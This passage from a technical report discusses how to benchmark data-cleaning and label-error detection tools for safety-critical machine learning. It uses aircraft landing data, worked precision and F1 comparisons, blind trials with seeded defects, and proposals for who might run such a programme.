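A tool may do well on one data set by luck or because its developers tuned it to that set, so researchers have built benchmarks that cover many data sets. *CleanML* (2021) compares data-cleaning methods on 14 data sets with real errors and finds that cleaning doesn't always improve the model trained afterwards. *AQuA* (2023) compares methods of finding wrong labels in images, text, time series and tables. *DataPerf* (2022) includes a contest in which methods rank training samples for correction. A method scores higher if fewer corrections are needed for a model to do nearly as well as one trained on clean data.

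If 30 of 100,000 landing labels are dangerously wrong, correcting them may hardly change a model's average accuracy, so a method that ranks them last for correction could still score best on a benchmark based on accuracy. For safety, the benchmark would have to measure the rate of dangerous errors instead.

Rankings can change from one data set to another even if the tools themselves behave in exactly the same way. Suppose tool A finds 90% of wrong labels and falsely flags 2% of correct ones, while tool B finds 70% and falsely flags 0.2%. Benchmarks often combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ in a single score:

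$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For two data sets of 10,000 labels each, the results are:

| Wrong labels in the data | Tool | Found | False alarms | Precision | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | A | 900 | 180 | 83% | **0.87** |
| 1,000 | B | 700 | 18 | 97% | 0.81 |
| 50 | A | 45 | 199 | 18% | 0.31 |
| 50 | B | 35 | 20 | 64% | **0.67** |

A does better on the data with many errors, and B on the data with few. Benchmarks that add artificial errors often use high error rates to give more errors to count, so the method that does best on them may be the wrong choice for carefully labelled data. The landing team might still prefer A in both cases, because checking 244 flags against the video takes a few hours and A finds ten errors that B misses.

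Real tools also behave differently from one data set to the next, as Cleanlab did when MLEAP swapped the classifier behind it. They can do worse than a simple baseline, as happened in Penquitt and colleagues' search for missing labels in driving data. A useful benchmark for safety would therefore include a simple baseline, vary the error rate, and report recall and false alarms separately for each kind of defect. A team could then look up the results for data like its own.

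### Shared data and blind trials

A community programme could start with one shared data set whose defects the organisers know. Recorded landings from a light aircraft would be suitable, because video provides independent labels and the data contain no personal information. The organisers would release some landings with a list of their defects for developers to practise on, and keep the rest secret for testing.

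In a blind trial, the people who run the check don't know which defects the data contain, or whether there are any. Some copies of the data should have no seeded defects, because a tool that always raises an alarm would otherwise get a perfect score. The organisers can publish a cryptographic hash of the defect list before the trial and the list itself when it ends, to prove that they haven't changed it. They should replace the secret data from time to time, since every published result helps developers to tune their tools to it.

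The same data could provide the trial that Banks and Ashmore's nine areas have never had. The organisers would seed one defect for each area:

| Area | Possible seeded defect |
|---|---|
| D1, intent of requirements | Thirty landings on a surface that no requirement mentions |
| D2, no bias | Nearly all flight samples from one strip and nearly all touchdowns from another |
| D3, enough data | No landings in rain at night |
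| D4, correct form and meaning | One recorder's heights in metres instead of feet |
| D5, abnormal conditions | No samples with a failed altimeter |
| D6, no contradictions | Gentle touchdowns with the same readings as steady flight |
| D7, standards | Some labels that follow an outdated project definition |
| D8, target computer | Heights without the delay that the aircraft's computer adds |
| D9, verifiable | No severe-gust landings left for verification, because all of them are in the training data |

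Separate teams would then review the data, each with one area missing from its list. Suppose 18 teams take part, two for each missing area. If the 16 teams with D6 on their lists find the contradictory touchdowns and the two teams without it don't, that is good evidence for including D6. If the list made no difference and exactly two teams missed the defect, the chance that they would be those two is 1 in 153. If teams find a defect just as often without the matching area, the area may be redundant, at least for defects of that kind. The participants should be engineers who haven't read the full list, who may be hard to find because the list is public.

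This design tests whether each area is useful, but not whether the nine together are enough. To test that, the organisers need defects that don't come from the list, preferably from real incidents. If every team using all nine areas misses a defect, that would suggest a gap in the list. For comparison, other teams should use the four properties of Ashmore and colleagues, or no list at all, since experienced engineers may find most defects without one.

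### Failures and incidents

Developers have little reason to publish a trial in which their tool found nothing useful, so published trials probably make checks look better than they are. Organisers can reduce this bias by registering every trial in advance and publishing all the results. Another team can save weeks of work by reading MLEAP's account of its speech trials.

Incident reports would show which defects matter. After an accident or near miss, investigators could record which version of the data the system had learned from, whether a data defect contributed, and which checks the data had passed. Any defect that passed a check meant to find it is a known miss. Organisers could seed similar defects in later trials to make the seeded errors more like original ones. But incident reports alone can't provide a recall figure, because they omit defects that a check caught in time and those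 that have yet to cause harm.

Tracing an incident to the training data requires records that many developers don't keep. Investigators who can't attribute a wrong output to particular samples could still test a suspected cause by correcting the data and retraining the model.

### Who could run the programme

LNE is a plausible organiser. It has carried out more than 950 evaluations of AI systems since 2008, according to EASA's report, and from 2018 to 2022 it ran a challenge in which teams tested weed-detecting farm robots. The Safety-Critical Systems Club brings together engineers from several industries, and its journal could publish negative results. Regulators such as EASA can't easily endorse a commercial tool, but they could fund trials and accept the results as part of the evidence for tool qualification. A defence laboratory or a flying school could record the landings.

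Confidentiality is a serious obstacle. MLEAP's public report leaves out details that its partners wanted to keep private, and companies are usually even more reluctant to reveal faults in their own data, because they could lose customers or have the faults used against them in court. One solution is for a company to run a sealed version of each tool on its own premises, with an observer present, and publish only how many seeded defects the tool found and how many false alarms it raised. Another is to share synthetic landings, whose defects the organisers know exactly, though a tool that works on these may still fail on real recordings.

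Most of the effort goes into producing a trustworthy set of reference labels. Landing videos take little effort because the label changes only a few times in each one. Street scenes or medical images may need several experts per image, and the experts may still disagree. Practical constraints also kept the MLEAP team from retraining the damage-detection model as a full Cleanlab check requires, and technical problems kept it from examining the dent model's internal features. A programme should therefore secure access to the models, and time to retrain them, before it chooses the data.

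An individual team needn't wait for any of this. In the example with 300 seeded labels, people had to compare only 160 flagged samples with the video, because the other 240 were already on the list of changes. At one minute each, that takes less than three hours, and auditing 500 unflagged labels takes another day or so.
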